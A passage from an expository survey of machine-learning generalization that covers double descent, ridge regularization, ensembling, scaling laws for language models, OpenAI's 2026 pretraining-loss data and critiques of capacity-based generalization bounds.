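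The theory describes networks in the lazy regime, where training barely changes the weights. d'Ascoli and colleagues tested it on five-layer networks that sorted simplified CIFAR-10 images into two classes. They pushed the networks toward lazy training by multiplying the output by a large constant. When training was close to lazy, the test error of an average of 20 networks with different initial weights was roughly flat past the threshold, as predicted. When the networks had more freedom to learn features, the error of the average dipped around the threshold and then rose. The theory therefore seems less reliable past the peak for networks that learn their own features.

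Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, studied the second fall in an ordinary trained network by counting the directions that the data determine. They measured how sharply the training loss curves in each direction around the final weights. If these curvatures are λ₁, λ₂, … and z is a constant, the effective dimensionality is

λ₁/(λ₁ + z) + λ₂/(λ₂ + z) + …

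A strongly curved direction counts as nearly 1 and a flat one as nearly 0. With z = 1, directions with curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01 contribute a total of about 1.5. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, once the training loss was near zero, widening the network lowered both its effective dimensionality and its test loss. The measure is useful only for comparing networks of the same type, because rewriting a network in an equivalent form can change the curvatures. It also describes the second fall more than it explains it, since it doesn't account for why training a wider network reaches a flatter solution.

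### Why test error can peak during training

The researchers who ran the 2019 experiments suggested that longer training acts like a larger model, because it increases the number of examples a network can fit. Heckel and Yilmaz disagree in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020). They measured variance in a convolutional network and found that it kept rising throughout training. If so, the second fall in test error must come from bias. They also show that double descent can occur in models with far fewer parameters than examples, which never reach an interpolation threshold.

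In their explanation, a model learns different features at different speeds. Consider gradient descent from zero in linear regression with many examples and unrelated features. Let S be the signal that a feature carries, and let r be the step size times the feature's variance. After t steps, that feature contributes approximately

S(1 − r)^(2t) + (σ²/n) × (1 − (1 − r)^t)²

to the test error. The first part is signal not yet learned, which shrinks. The second is noise already fitted, which grows toward σ²/n. Their sum is U-shaped, and a larger r moves its lowest point to an earlier step. Two U-shaped curves with different lowest points can add up to double descent.

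Heckel and Yilmaz illustrate this with two features that carry the same signal, S = 2.25. One has a standard deviation of 1 and the other 0.15, so with a step size of 0.05 the model learns the first about 44 times faster. Suppose the noise is high, with σ²/n = 2. Test error, excluding the noise in new labels, starts at 4.5 and drops to about 3.2 after 15 steps. It climbs to 3.8 by step 75 as the model fits noise along the fast feature, then drops to 3.1 around step 670 as it learns the slow one. With further training it rises toward 4.

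The two dips in the original curve suggest that no single stopping time suits both features. A possible remedy is to give the slow feature a step size 44 times larger. Both curves then reach their lowest point at about step 15, where the total is only 2.1.

In deep networks, different layers learn at different speeds. Heckel and Yilmaz found that the convolutional layers of a five-layer network learned faster than its final layer, and that the later layers of ResNet-18 learned faster than the early ones. Adjusting the step sizes of individual layers removed the peak from both networks and significantly lowered the test error at the best stopping point. This is good evidence that the difference in speeds causes the peak, because they changed the speeds directly. However, their theorems cover only linear regression and a two-layer network, and for the network they prove only an upper bound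 on test error.

Differences in speed explain how test error can fall twice, but they do less to explain how a network can predict well after it has also fitted the wrong labels. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, looked inside the network for an explanation. They gave 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label, then trained fully connected networks with two and four hidden layers for a million epochs and one with six hidden layers for 100,000.

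Only the largest network showed double descent. For about 100 epochs it fitted the correctly labeled images but not the wrong labels. It then began to fit the wrong labels too, and its test loss rose. From about epoch 7,000, when it had fitted both kinds of label well, its test loss fell again. All three networks eventually fitted the correct and wrong labels about equally well, so a close fit alone does not cause the second fall.

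Kubo and colleagues then compared the network's internal signals for correctly labeled and mislabeled images of the same class, such as frogs. In the two larger networks, these signals became clearly different during training, especially in layers near the output. Correctly classified test images produced signals like those of correctly labeled training images. Around epoch 7,000, one unit in the second hidden layer of the largest network began to respond far more strongly than its neighbors. The researchers propose that this unit helps compress the general pattern into a small part of the network, which leaves the rest free to memorize wrong labels.

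The evidence for this proposal is only suggestive. The four-layer network separated the signals about as well as the six-layer one but had no second fall, and both smaller networks developed unusually strong units late in training without a second fall. Timing is also weaker evidence than an intervention such as switching the unit off. The researchers call the final state benign overfitting, but a falling test loss does not show that a network predicts nearly as well as possible.

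### Tuning a penalty on large weights

If the peak comes from very large weights, penalizing large weights should remove it. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, prove that it does in one setting. The inputs have d independent standard Gaussian features, and the labels are a linear function of them plus noise of variance σ². Ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimize

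‖Xw − y‖² + λ‖w‖²

If β is the vector of true weights, the penalty with the lowest expected test error is

λ = dσ² / ‖β‖²

for any number of examples. With this penalty, the expected test error is σ² plus the average of

σ² / (s₁² + λ) + σ² / (s₂² + λ) + … + σ² / (s_d² + λ)

where s₁ to s_d are the singular values of the training inputs, counting zeros. However small a singular value is, its term cannot exceed σ²/λ, which equals ‖β‖²/d, so all d terms together never exceed ‖β‖², the error of always predicting zero. An extra example can raise singular values but never lower them, so more data never increases the expected test error.

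The earlier example with 1,000 equally useful features, a total signal of 10 and a noise variance of 0.1 shows the size of the effect. The best penalty is λ = 10. A standard approximation from random-matrix theory then gives these expected test errors for a model with all the features.

| Training examples | No penalty | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | infinite | 1.1 |
| 1,100 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

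Nakkiran and colleagues prove a matching result for model size. If a model is trained on a random d-dimensional projection of its inputs, with the best penalty for each d, increasing d never raises the expected test error. Both theorems hold for finite numbers of examples and any true weights, whereas most earlier results required the numbers of examples and parameters to grow without limit.

The assumptions are restrictive. The features must be Gaussian and vary equally in all directions, the true relationship must be linear, and the penalty must be the best possible, which in practice means tuning it on held-out data. The researchers also construct a case with non-Gaussian inputs and noise that depends on the input, where more data hurts even with the best ridge penalty. For Gaussian features with unequal variances, they only conjecture that more data never hurts.

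In their experiments, a well-tuned penalty also removed the peak from random-feature classifiers and convolutional networks. This may be another reason Yang and colleagues usually saw test error fall steadily. They trained with a penalty on large weights, and the stronger of the two penalties they compared gave lower variance. Most of the 2019 runs that showed a peak had no such penalty.

### Averaging over networks

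Averaging the predictions of several networks reduces variance. Adlam and Pennington consider networks trained from k_P sets of initial weights on each of k_D independent training sets. They show that averaging all the predictions divides V_P by k_P, V_D by k_D, and the interaction V_PD by k_P k_D. Since only the interaction becomes infinite in their model, averaging over either source of randomness can remove the peak. Averaging over initial weights is usually the practical option, since few people have several independent training sets.

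d'Ascoli and colleagues find likewise that with K models trained on the same data, the parts of the error that cause the peak shrink in proportion to 1/K. In the examples they plot, averaging infinitely many models with almost no ridge penalty beats a single model with the best penalty.

Cheng and Spiegel tested a Bayesian form of averaging on deep networks in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026). A Bayesian predictor starts from a prior, a distribution over plausible weights, and averages the predictions of all possible weights according to how plausible they are given the data. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a deep network, so they approximated it. They added random noise to every step of gradient descent, which keeps the weights moving among plausible settings, and averaged the predicted probabilities along eight such runs.

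They trained five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing every label with a random one. They measured cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, in nats. With ten equally likely labels, the best possible strategy on average is to give each label a probability of 0.1, which gives a cross-entropy of ln 10, or 2.303 nats. At width 14, near the threshold, single networks averaged 8.659 nats, while the approximate Bayesian average scored 2.303 nats.

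Averaging the predictions of several networks can greatly reduce the loss. Suppose ten networks each give a probability of 99.1% to a different class and 0.1% to each of the other nine. On random labels, each network's average loss is about 6.2 nats, because nine times out of ten it gives the correct label a probability of only 0.1%. The average of their predictions gives every class a probability of 10%, for a loss of 2.303 nats.

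However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging. The Bayesian runs also had a prior that pulled the weights toward plausible values and noise that made exact fitting harder, while the single networks had no weight penalty. Cheng and Spiegel also averaged ordinary networks in a slightly different design. With 20% label noise, test error fell steadily with width once they averaged 32 networks. With fully random labels, averaging 16 networks shrank the peak but did not remove it. Averaging more networks might have removed it, but the prior and the added noise probably account for some of the Bayesian result.

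Their theory caps a trained network's excess test loss, meaning its loss beyond the unavoidable minimum, by a sum of four terms:

- a term for the mismatch between the true source of the data and the closest source that the model can represent;
- the unavoidable cost of not knowing which member of the model family is correct, in the worst case;
- the extra cost of the chosen prior;
- the largest gap, over all members of the family, between the loss of the single best-fitting network and that of the Bayesian average.

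With random labels, the mismatch term is zero, because a network whose final layer is all zeros gives every class a probability of 10%. The unavoidable loss never shrinks as the family grows, so it cannot produce a second fall. The peak therefore most likely comes from the gap between single networks and the Bayesian average, and the measured difference of 6.356 nats supports this.

But the bound does not establish that this gap causes the peak, because, like the classical capacity bounds, it is only an upper limit on test loss. Cheng and Spiegel do not show that the bound is close to the real loss of deep networks, nor do they estimate the unavoidable cost, the cost of the prior or the worst-case gap. The measured difference is guaranteed to be a lower bound on the worst-case gap only if the noisy runs sample the Bayesian distribution exactly. Longer runs and smaller steps changed the average's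 loss by less than 0.02 nats, but some individual predictions still shifted, so the runs may not have converged. With realistic labels, the mismatch term need not be zero and could also contribute to the peak.

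## Language models and prediction from measured scaling laws

Developers of language models have often plotted loss against model size, and the curves fall smoothly without a peak. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) observe that double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models or vision transformers. They suggest regularization as a likely reason. A simpler explanation for language models trained on plentiful text is that they never come close to fitting their data exactly.

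A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, so every token in the training text serves as a label. In the experiments of Belkin and colleagues, the interpolation threshold lay near one parameter per target number, so tokens per parameter is a rough guide to where a language model lies relative to that threshold. Chinchilla, which DeepMind described in 2022, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Many developers now train smaller models on far more tokens per parameter, because smaller models cost less to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) describes current practice as reaching 2,000 tokens per parameter.

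The exact formula for linear regression with Gaussian features multiplies the unexplained variation by only about 1.05 at 20 examples per feature, and by about 1.0005 at 2,000. A transformer is not a linear regression, but it would have to behave very differently from one for a double descent peak to noticeably affect its error at such high ratios.

Developers have also usually trained language models on only about one pass through the text. Each batch is then new to the model, so the loss on that batch, measured before the weights change, estimates test loss. Training loss therefore can't fall well below test loss, as it does when a network sees the same 50,000 photographs 4,000 times. The transformers in "Deep Double Descent" did show a peak, but they were trained on at most 200,000 sentence pairs.

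Language models of this kind are therefore on the left side of the classical curve, where bias is large, variance is small and extra parameters help. Their steady improvement with size doesn't contradict the textbook account. If the amount of text stays fixed, the rising side of the U can even appear. Kim and colleagues point to a plot in OpenAI's 2020 scaling paper that shows the loss eventually rising as parameters were added, although each model saw the text only once.

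### Repeated text

Developers are running short of new text for training. Kim and colleagues use estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation used for pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, grows fourfold each year. Developers who run out of new text can repeat what they have, which makes it possible again for models to memorize it.

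In 2022, Danny Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on text in which a small part was repeated and the rest appeared only once. When they repeated 0.1% of the text 100 times, so that it made up a tenth of all training tokens, a model with 800 million parameters performed only as well as one half its size. Test loss could also rise midway through training. The researchers suspected that repetition does the most harm at an intermediate number of repeats, where the model can memorize the repeated text but needs much of its capacity to do so.

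Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, looked for a mechanism in a network small enough to draw. Each input has 10,000 features, of which only about ten are nonzero. The network compresses the input x into two numbers, h, and then tries to reconstruct all 10,000 features from them:

h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

With only two hidden numbers, the researchers could plot on a plane where the network puts each training example and each feature.

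With few training examples, the examples lay at the corners of a regular polygon, while the features were scattered irregularly. The network had stored each example separately, which helps little in reconstructing a new input. With many examples, five of the features lay at the corners of a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the other 9,995. It could then recover those five features in inputs it had never seen. At intermediate dataset sizes, neither arrangement was clean, and test loss, averaged over four random training sets, rose to a local peak.

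This is double descent over dataset size. It occurs without label noise because the correct output is the input. Some error is unavoidable because the model must compress 10,000 features into two numbers. The same kind of mismatch between data and model produced peaks on clean data in 2019.

Two outside researchers repeated the work. Adam Jermyn found the same three regimes, but general features appeared at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and the test loss in between climbed as high as 5,000 instead of about 1.01. Neither Jermyn nor the original researchers could explain the difference. Marius Hobbhahn still found the bump in test loss after cutting the number of features tenfold, and he also found it in versions with other loss functions.

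Jermyn also tested what makes the network switch. In the two-number model, general features appeared once the training set contained each feature roughly ten times, and changing the penalty on large weights did not move that point. The pattern was less clean with more hidden numbers. In a test with 30,000 examples, one example that appeared five times took the place of one of the five general features. This resembles what Hernandez and colleagues suspected happens in language models, where memorized passages use up capacity that general patterns need. However, Henighan and colleagues call their investigation "very preliminary" and leave open whether the idea extends to real models.

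Kim and colleagues tested whether larger language models still help when text is scarce. They limited training to 200 million tokens of web text and compared models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the usual settings, too many passes through the text raised the test loss, and so did too many parameters. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of passes and the learning rate (the size of the training steps) for each model. After rising with model size, the test loss did not fall a second time within the range they tried.

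They then tuned weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, much as a ridge penalty does. The best values were far higher than the customary 0.1.

| Parameters | Parameters per token | Best number of passes | Best weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.75 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 1.5 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 3 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 7 | 8 | 3.2 |

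With these settings, test loss fell steadily as models grew, up to a ratio of parameters to tokens 140 times Chinchilla's. Larger models still helped when text was scarce, but only with 8 to 32 times the customary weight decay. Kim and colleagues note that this agrees with the theory of optimally regularized regression. A developer who kept the customary weight decay would have wrongly concluded that the useful limit for this much text was about 600 million parameters.

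### Scaling laws in place of capacity bounds

Capacity bounds are far too loose for choosing the size of a language model. Since 2020, developers have instead trained a range of small models, fitted a curve to their losses and used it to predict a larger model's loss. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the finding behind this method, which is that loss falls predictably as model size, dataset size and computation increase. The relationship follows a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

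A common form of the law, for a model with N parameters and D training tokens, is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. Developers fit E, A, B, α and β to their measurements. The second term resembles the approximation error of capacity theory, and the third resembles its estimation error, except that estimation error grows with the size of the family and B/D^β does not depend on N. The predicted loss never rises as N increases, so the formula cannot represent either the classical U or a peak at the threshold. It describes models that are not overfitting, and developers have to establish separately that a planned model will not overfit.

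A later law for repeated text, by Muennighoff and colleagues, has the same limitation. Its predicted loss never rises with the number of passes over the data, but Kim and colleagues found that actual loss does. They report that Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged the discrepancy and excluded most of the overfitted runs when fitting their curve.

For their own well-regularized models on 200 million tokens, Kim and colleagues fitted

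L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions. The formula gives a loss of 3.60 for 300 million parameters and 3.47 for 1.4 billion. To extrapolate to a model ten times larger, put N = 14. The last term drops to about 0.003, so the predicted loss is 3.43. The first increase, less than fivefold, lowered the loss by about 0.13, and another tenfold increase would lower it by only about 0.03. No single model trained this way should do better than 3.43, however large it is.

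That forecast is less certain than its two decimal places suggest, because the researchers fitted three constants to only four model sizes. When they repeated the exercise with different random seeds, the estimated limit changed by up to 0.02, almost as much as the predicted gain from 1.4 to 14 billion parameters.

The limit also comes from the training recipe, not the text. Kim and colleagues trained several models of 300 million parameters from different random starts and averaged their predictions. Three models together beat 3.43, the predicted limit for a single model of any size, and the fitted limit for a very large number of them was 3.34. Choosing settings for the group instead of for one model lowered this limit to 3.27. The best settings had more passes over the text and less weight decay, so each model overfitted more. This would make sense if averaging cancels part of each model's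 error, as it does near the peak in random-feature models. Kim and colleagues instead favor the explanation that each model happens to learn different useful features.

A single model of 300 million parameters, trained to imitate a group of eight models, kept 83% of the group's advantage. It also beat 3.43, the lowest loss that the fitted law predicts for ordinary training at any model size. A 300-million-parameter model can therefore represent a better predictor than ordinary training would find, so lack of capacity did not hold the small models back.

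### Where the power law comes from

Solvable linear models give one explanation for the shape of the curve. Suppose that labels have no noise and depend on infinitely many independent directions in the data, and that the i-th direction carries an amount of signal equal to 1/i^(1+a). A model with N well-chosen features and plenty of data learns the N strongest directions and misses the rest. Its error is

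1/(N+1)^(1+a) + 1/(N+2)^(1+a) + … ≈ 1/(aN^a)

which is a power law in N. With a = 0.5, a model with 100 features has an error of about 0.2, and one with 400 features has an error of about 0.1.

If examples are scarce instead, n examples can determine only about n directions, and with suitable regularization the error falls roughly as 1/n^a. The smaller of N and n limits the result. The exponent a comes from the spectrum, which is how the signal is spread over the data, so a better optimizer would change it little. If the number of directions is finite, the power law eventually stops holding.

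These linear models are closely related to the ones that produce double descent. Without regularization, their test error still peaks when the number of features is close to the number of examples. The same data and family of models can therefore produce either a smooth power law or a sharp peak, depending on the penalty and the ratio of features to examples. These calculations also leave out the fact that language models learn their features, so the theory explains the general shape of the law better than the exponent of any particular model.

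Measured exponents are small. Kim and colleagues give Chinchilla's exponent for model size as 0.34, which means that doubling the number of parameters removes about a fifth of the loss due to limited size. Halving that part of the loss takes nearly eight times as many parameters. If the data exponent is similar, halving the part due to limited data takes nearly eight times as many tokens, and halving both takes about sixty times as much computation. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* argues from this that the 2020 plots show steady improvement but also show that language models use additional resources poorly.

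### The correction of the 2020 law

The main practical use of a scaling law is to decide how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text. The training computation C is roughly proportional to N × D, so at fixed C, doubling N means halving D. Minimizing L(N, D) under that constraint gives a best model size proportional to C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, the best N and the best D both grow as the square root of C.

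OpenAI's 2020 scaling law and the 2022 law from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained Chinchilla, differ on how to divide computation between model size and training text. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, by Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, compares the two. In a talk on that work, Porian and colleagues said the best model size grows in proportion to C^0.88 under the 2020 law, or C^0.73 after an adjustment, and C^0.5 under the 2022 law, where C is the amount of training computation. With a hundred times the computation, the adjusted 2020 law calls for a model 29 times larger and only 3.5 times as much text, while the 2022 law calls for increasing both tenfold.

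Hoffmann and colleagues based their rule on more than 400 trained models. They attributed their disagreement with the 2020 experiments to differences in set-up. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, lists these differences: Hoffmann and colleagues used later checkpoints, larger models, a different learning-rate schedule, and numbers of training tokens that varied between runs. They thought the schedule was particularly important, because the 2020 experiments had not adapted it to the length of each run.

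Porian and colleagues tested this by reproducing the 2020 law on two collections of web text and then changing one thing at a time. They traced the gap to three causes:

- The 2020 calculation left out the computation in the network's last layer, which is a large share of the total in a small model.
- The initial period in which the learning rate ramps up was too long for small models.
- The optimizer's settings needed tuning separately at each scale.

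With all three corrected, their results agreed closely with the 2022 law. Adapting the learning rate decay was not essential, contrary to what Hoffmann and colleagues had supposed. Two of the causes made small models look worse than they were, which exaggerated the benefit of increasing model size. A straight line can fit such measurements well and still have the wrong slope.

The 2022 paper estimated the best model size in three ways, one of which was to fit the formula for L(N, D). Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to replicate that fit and found problems with the published estimates. Their corrected version fits the data better and agrees with the other two methods, so it still supports the advice to scale parameters and text equally. *(Mis)Fitting* describes replication as a recurring difficulty in the scaling-law literature.

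These errors were much smaller than the one in the textbook maxim about zero training error. Both laws correctly predicted that larger models trained on more text would have lower loss. They differed on the proportions, which determine how a developer divides a budget between model size and training text. Following the 2020 advice meant training models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

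### The faster fall in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI released data relevant to how well such laws forecast progress over several years. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers track pretraining loss as a common measure for safety standards, and published OpenAI's own record to encourage others. OpenAI tested 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

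The chart shows log-perplexity, which is the cross-entropy loss averaged over all tokens (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

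METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, fitted two joined straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

A standard scaling law suggests instead that the loss should fall by less each year. If computation grows fourfold every year and developers use it to increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion, then with an exponent of about 0.34 for each, the loss above E shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.17), or by about 21% a year. Each year's fall should then be about 21% smaller than the last. If the yearly fall became seven times larger, either the growth of computation must have sped up enormously or something that the law holds constant must have changed.

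The chart cannot show which, because its horizontal axis is the date. A scaling law relates loss to parameters, tokens and computation, but does not describe how fast a company increases them. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation, which would come much closer to testing the law.

The contrast is partly due to a slow start. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw presents this as the default explanation, not an established fact, but it fits the flat stretch in the data better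 than a steady trend that suddenly accelerated. If it is right, the sharp fall was largely delayed progress. The average fall from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.76 in 2026 is about 0.06 a year, which lies between METR's two slopes.

Better recipes would also break the trend, because a law fitted to one recipe doesn't predict the results of the next. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the effect by combining the published training recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two factors multiply, a developer in 2025 could match a 2019 result with about 1/44 of the computation. Patel and Han used very small training runs and judged models by test questions instead of loss, so the factors may differ for the largest models.

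Some of the break could be a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz relays a concern that the figures may not correct for a new way of dividing text into tokens that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so failing to correct for the change would hide some of the earlier progress and exaggerate the later speed-up. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve comes from the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this. A change in token length also could not by itself explain a rapid fall among models that were all released after the change.

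Even a correct forecast of loss is not enough to predict what a model will be able to do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied to OpenAI with a curve showing that loss falls over time for Anthropic's models too. Kaplan writes that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practice tasks such as writing code and solving science problems.

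OpenAI's loss data also show a break that two broader measures of capability, ECI and MCI, do not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that the measures differ because models vary in how well they use additional output tokens, which loss on a fixed text doesn't measure. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months, compared with nearly three years at the earlier rate. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as objecting that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

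## Whether the classical theory was wrong or misapplied

Large networks that fit noisy data exactly and still predict well do not contradict any theorem of classical learning theory. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the theorems guarantee a small gap between training and test error only if the family of models has limited capacity or if training trades some fit for simplicity. Networks trained to an exact fit meet neither condition. Still, a theory of prediction that does not cover the most successful predictors has failed in some sense, and researchers disagree about how. Some blame capacity theory itself. Others think that theorists neglected a suitable theorem they already had, or that they measured the size of models in the wrong way.

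### Networks that fit random labels

The case against capacity theory starts from an experiment that preceded the double descent papers. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several networks on CIFAR-10, first with the true labels and then with a random label on every image. They left the optimizer and its settings unchanged. These are their results without weight decay or data augmentation:

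| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

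Random labels have no relation to the images, so test accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing. But the networks memorized the training labels almost perfectly, and training took only slightly longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels drawn from a thousand classes.

This result makes capacity bounds uninformative for these networks. Such a bound adds a penalty to training error. The penalty depends on the family of models, and sometimes on the inputs, but not on the labels, so it is the same for true and random labels. With random labels, the Inception network had zero training error and about 90% test error, so a valid penalty must be at least about 90 percentage points. With the true labels, training error was also zero, so the bound allows a test error of about 90% or more, although the actual test error was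 about 14%.

The standard measures give even larger penalties. In a two-class version of the problem, a family of functions that can fit any labels has a Rademacher complexity of about one half. The bound doubles this, giving a penalty of about 1. If the family can fit any labels on n = 50,000 images, its VC dimension is at least 50,000, so √(VC dimension / n) is at least 1.

Fitting one set of random labels does not prove that a network can fit every set. Zhang and colleagues therefore also prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of dimension d. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, that is 103,072 weights, less than a tenth as many as any network in the table has.

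In the experiment, ordinary training found fits to random labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that this counts against one possible defence of capacity theory, that a network's real capacity is much smaller than it appears because training never finds many of the functions the network can represent. Explicit regularization does not explain the good results on true labels either. Weight decay raised the Inception network's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 86.03%. It stopped AlexNet from fitting random labels, but Inception still fitted them perfectly.

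### Bounds restricted to what training finds

The functions that training finds on true labels might still form a much smaller family than those it finds on random labels. After 2016, many theorists tried to describe this smaller family, usually by the size of the trained weights or their distance from their initial values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested several of the resulting generalization bounds on five-layer networks trained on MNIST digits. With m training examples, test error fell roughly as 1/m^0.43, while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. Ten times as much data cut the error by more than 60% but raised the bounds almost fivefold. The weights in these runs were updated after every example, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

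Weight-based measures are also sensitive to details that hardly affect predictions. *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) illustrates this with the path norm, which combines the weights along every route from input to output. For a ResNet-50 trained on small pictures of clothing, reducing the step size of the Adam optimizer from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm from about 0.1 to over 100,000, at least for small training sets, but barely changed the test error.

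Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that choosing a different capacity measure would not solve the problem. Capacity bounds rely on uniform convergence, which requires training error to be close to test error for every rule in a family at once. They constructed a case in which this requirement fails even when the family contains only rules that training returns, all with very low test error.

Their case is a linear classifier for two classes. Each input has a few coordinates that carry the signal and D coordinates of random noise, where D is much larger than the number of examples. Training is a single pass of gradient descent from zero. One can then calculate the classifier's score in favor of the correct label, which is positive when the classifier is right:

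- On a new input, the signal contributes 4 and the noise contributes a random amount, typically about 1 if there are 1,000 noise coordinates per example. The classifier is almost always right.
- On a training input, the noise contributes about +32, because the weights contain a copy of that input's noise. The total is about 36.
- On a training input with its noise reversed in sign, the noise contributes about −32. The total is about −28, so the classifier is wrong.

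The classifier therefore gets every example wrong in a dataset made by reversing the noise in its training data. Since the noise is symmetric, this bad dataset is exactly as likely as the original. A uniform bound may exclude a small fraction of possible datasets, but it has to exclude the same ones for every classifier. Each classifier has its own bad dataset, and together these are as likely as ordinary datasets, so the bound cannot exclude them all. If test error is at most ε, the bound on the gap is therefore at least 1 − ε.

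A trained network behaved the same way. Nagarajan and Kolter placed two classes on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units. Test error fell steadily as they increased the training set from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The network misclassified all the new points, although it classified random points well. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny irregularities near the training data. These irregularities rarely affect new inputs, but they make uniform convergence fail.

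This is strong evidence that choosing better families will not always make capacity bounds work. The proof covers constructed examples, so it does not establish that uniform convergence fails for every practical network. Nagarajan and Kolter note that uniform convergence might still work with explicit regularization such as weight decay. They also leave open the use of other tools, including algorithmic stability, which studies how much a fitted model changes when one training example changes.

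For noisy labels, Sterkenburg and colleagues give a much shorter argument. Suppose that even the best possible classifier is wrong on 20% of new examples. A classifier that fits its training data exactly then has zero training error and at least 20% test error, so the gap between them is at least 20 percentage points however much data there is. No theorem can prove that this gap vanishes, so a theory of benign overfitting has to bound test error directly.

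### Soft preferences in place of small families

Wilson disagrees that any of this requires new theory. In Wilson's view, the mistake was to rely on measures of how much a family of models could fit, when older theorems also account for a learner's soft inductive bias, which is its preference for some solutions over others.

Wilson illustrates this with a polynomial of degree 15 and a penalty that grows with the power of x, so training uses high powers only when low ones do not fit. On three problems of varying difficulty and over a range of dataset sizes, it matched or outperformed both a parabola and an unpenalized polynomial of degree 15. With the same kind of penalty, a polynomial of degree 150 gives reasonable fits to structured data and also fits pure noise perfectly. Few people would find this polynomial mysterious, although it behaves much like the networks of Zhang and colleagues.

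The same idea changes a standard Bayesian argument for medium-sized models. Bayesians often compare models by marginal likelihood, the probability that a model with parameters drawn at random from its prior would generate the training data. In an example from Christopher Bishop's 2006 textbook, marginal likelihood is highest for a polynomial of intermediate degree. Wilson attributes this result to a prior that treats all coefficients alike. Carl Rasmussen and Zoubin Ghahramani had found in 2000 that marginal likelihood can favor very large models if, under the prior, coefficients on higher-order terms are likely to be smaller. The best size depends on the prior, so the textbook example does not establish a general rule against large models.

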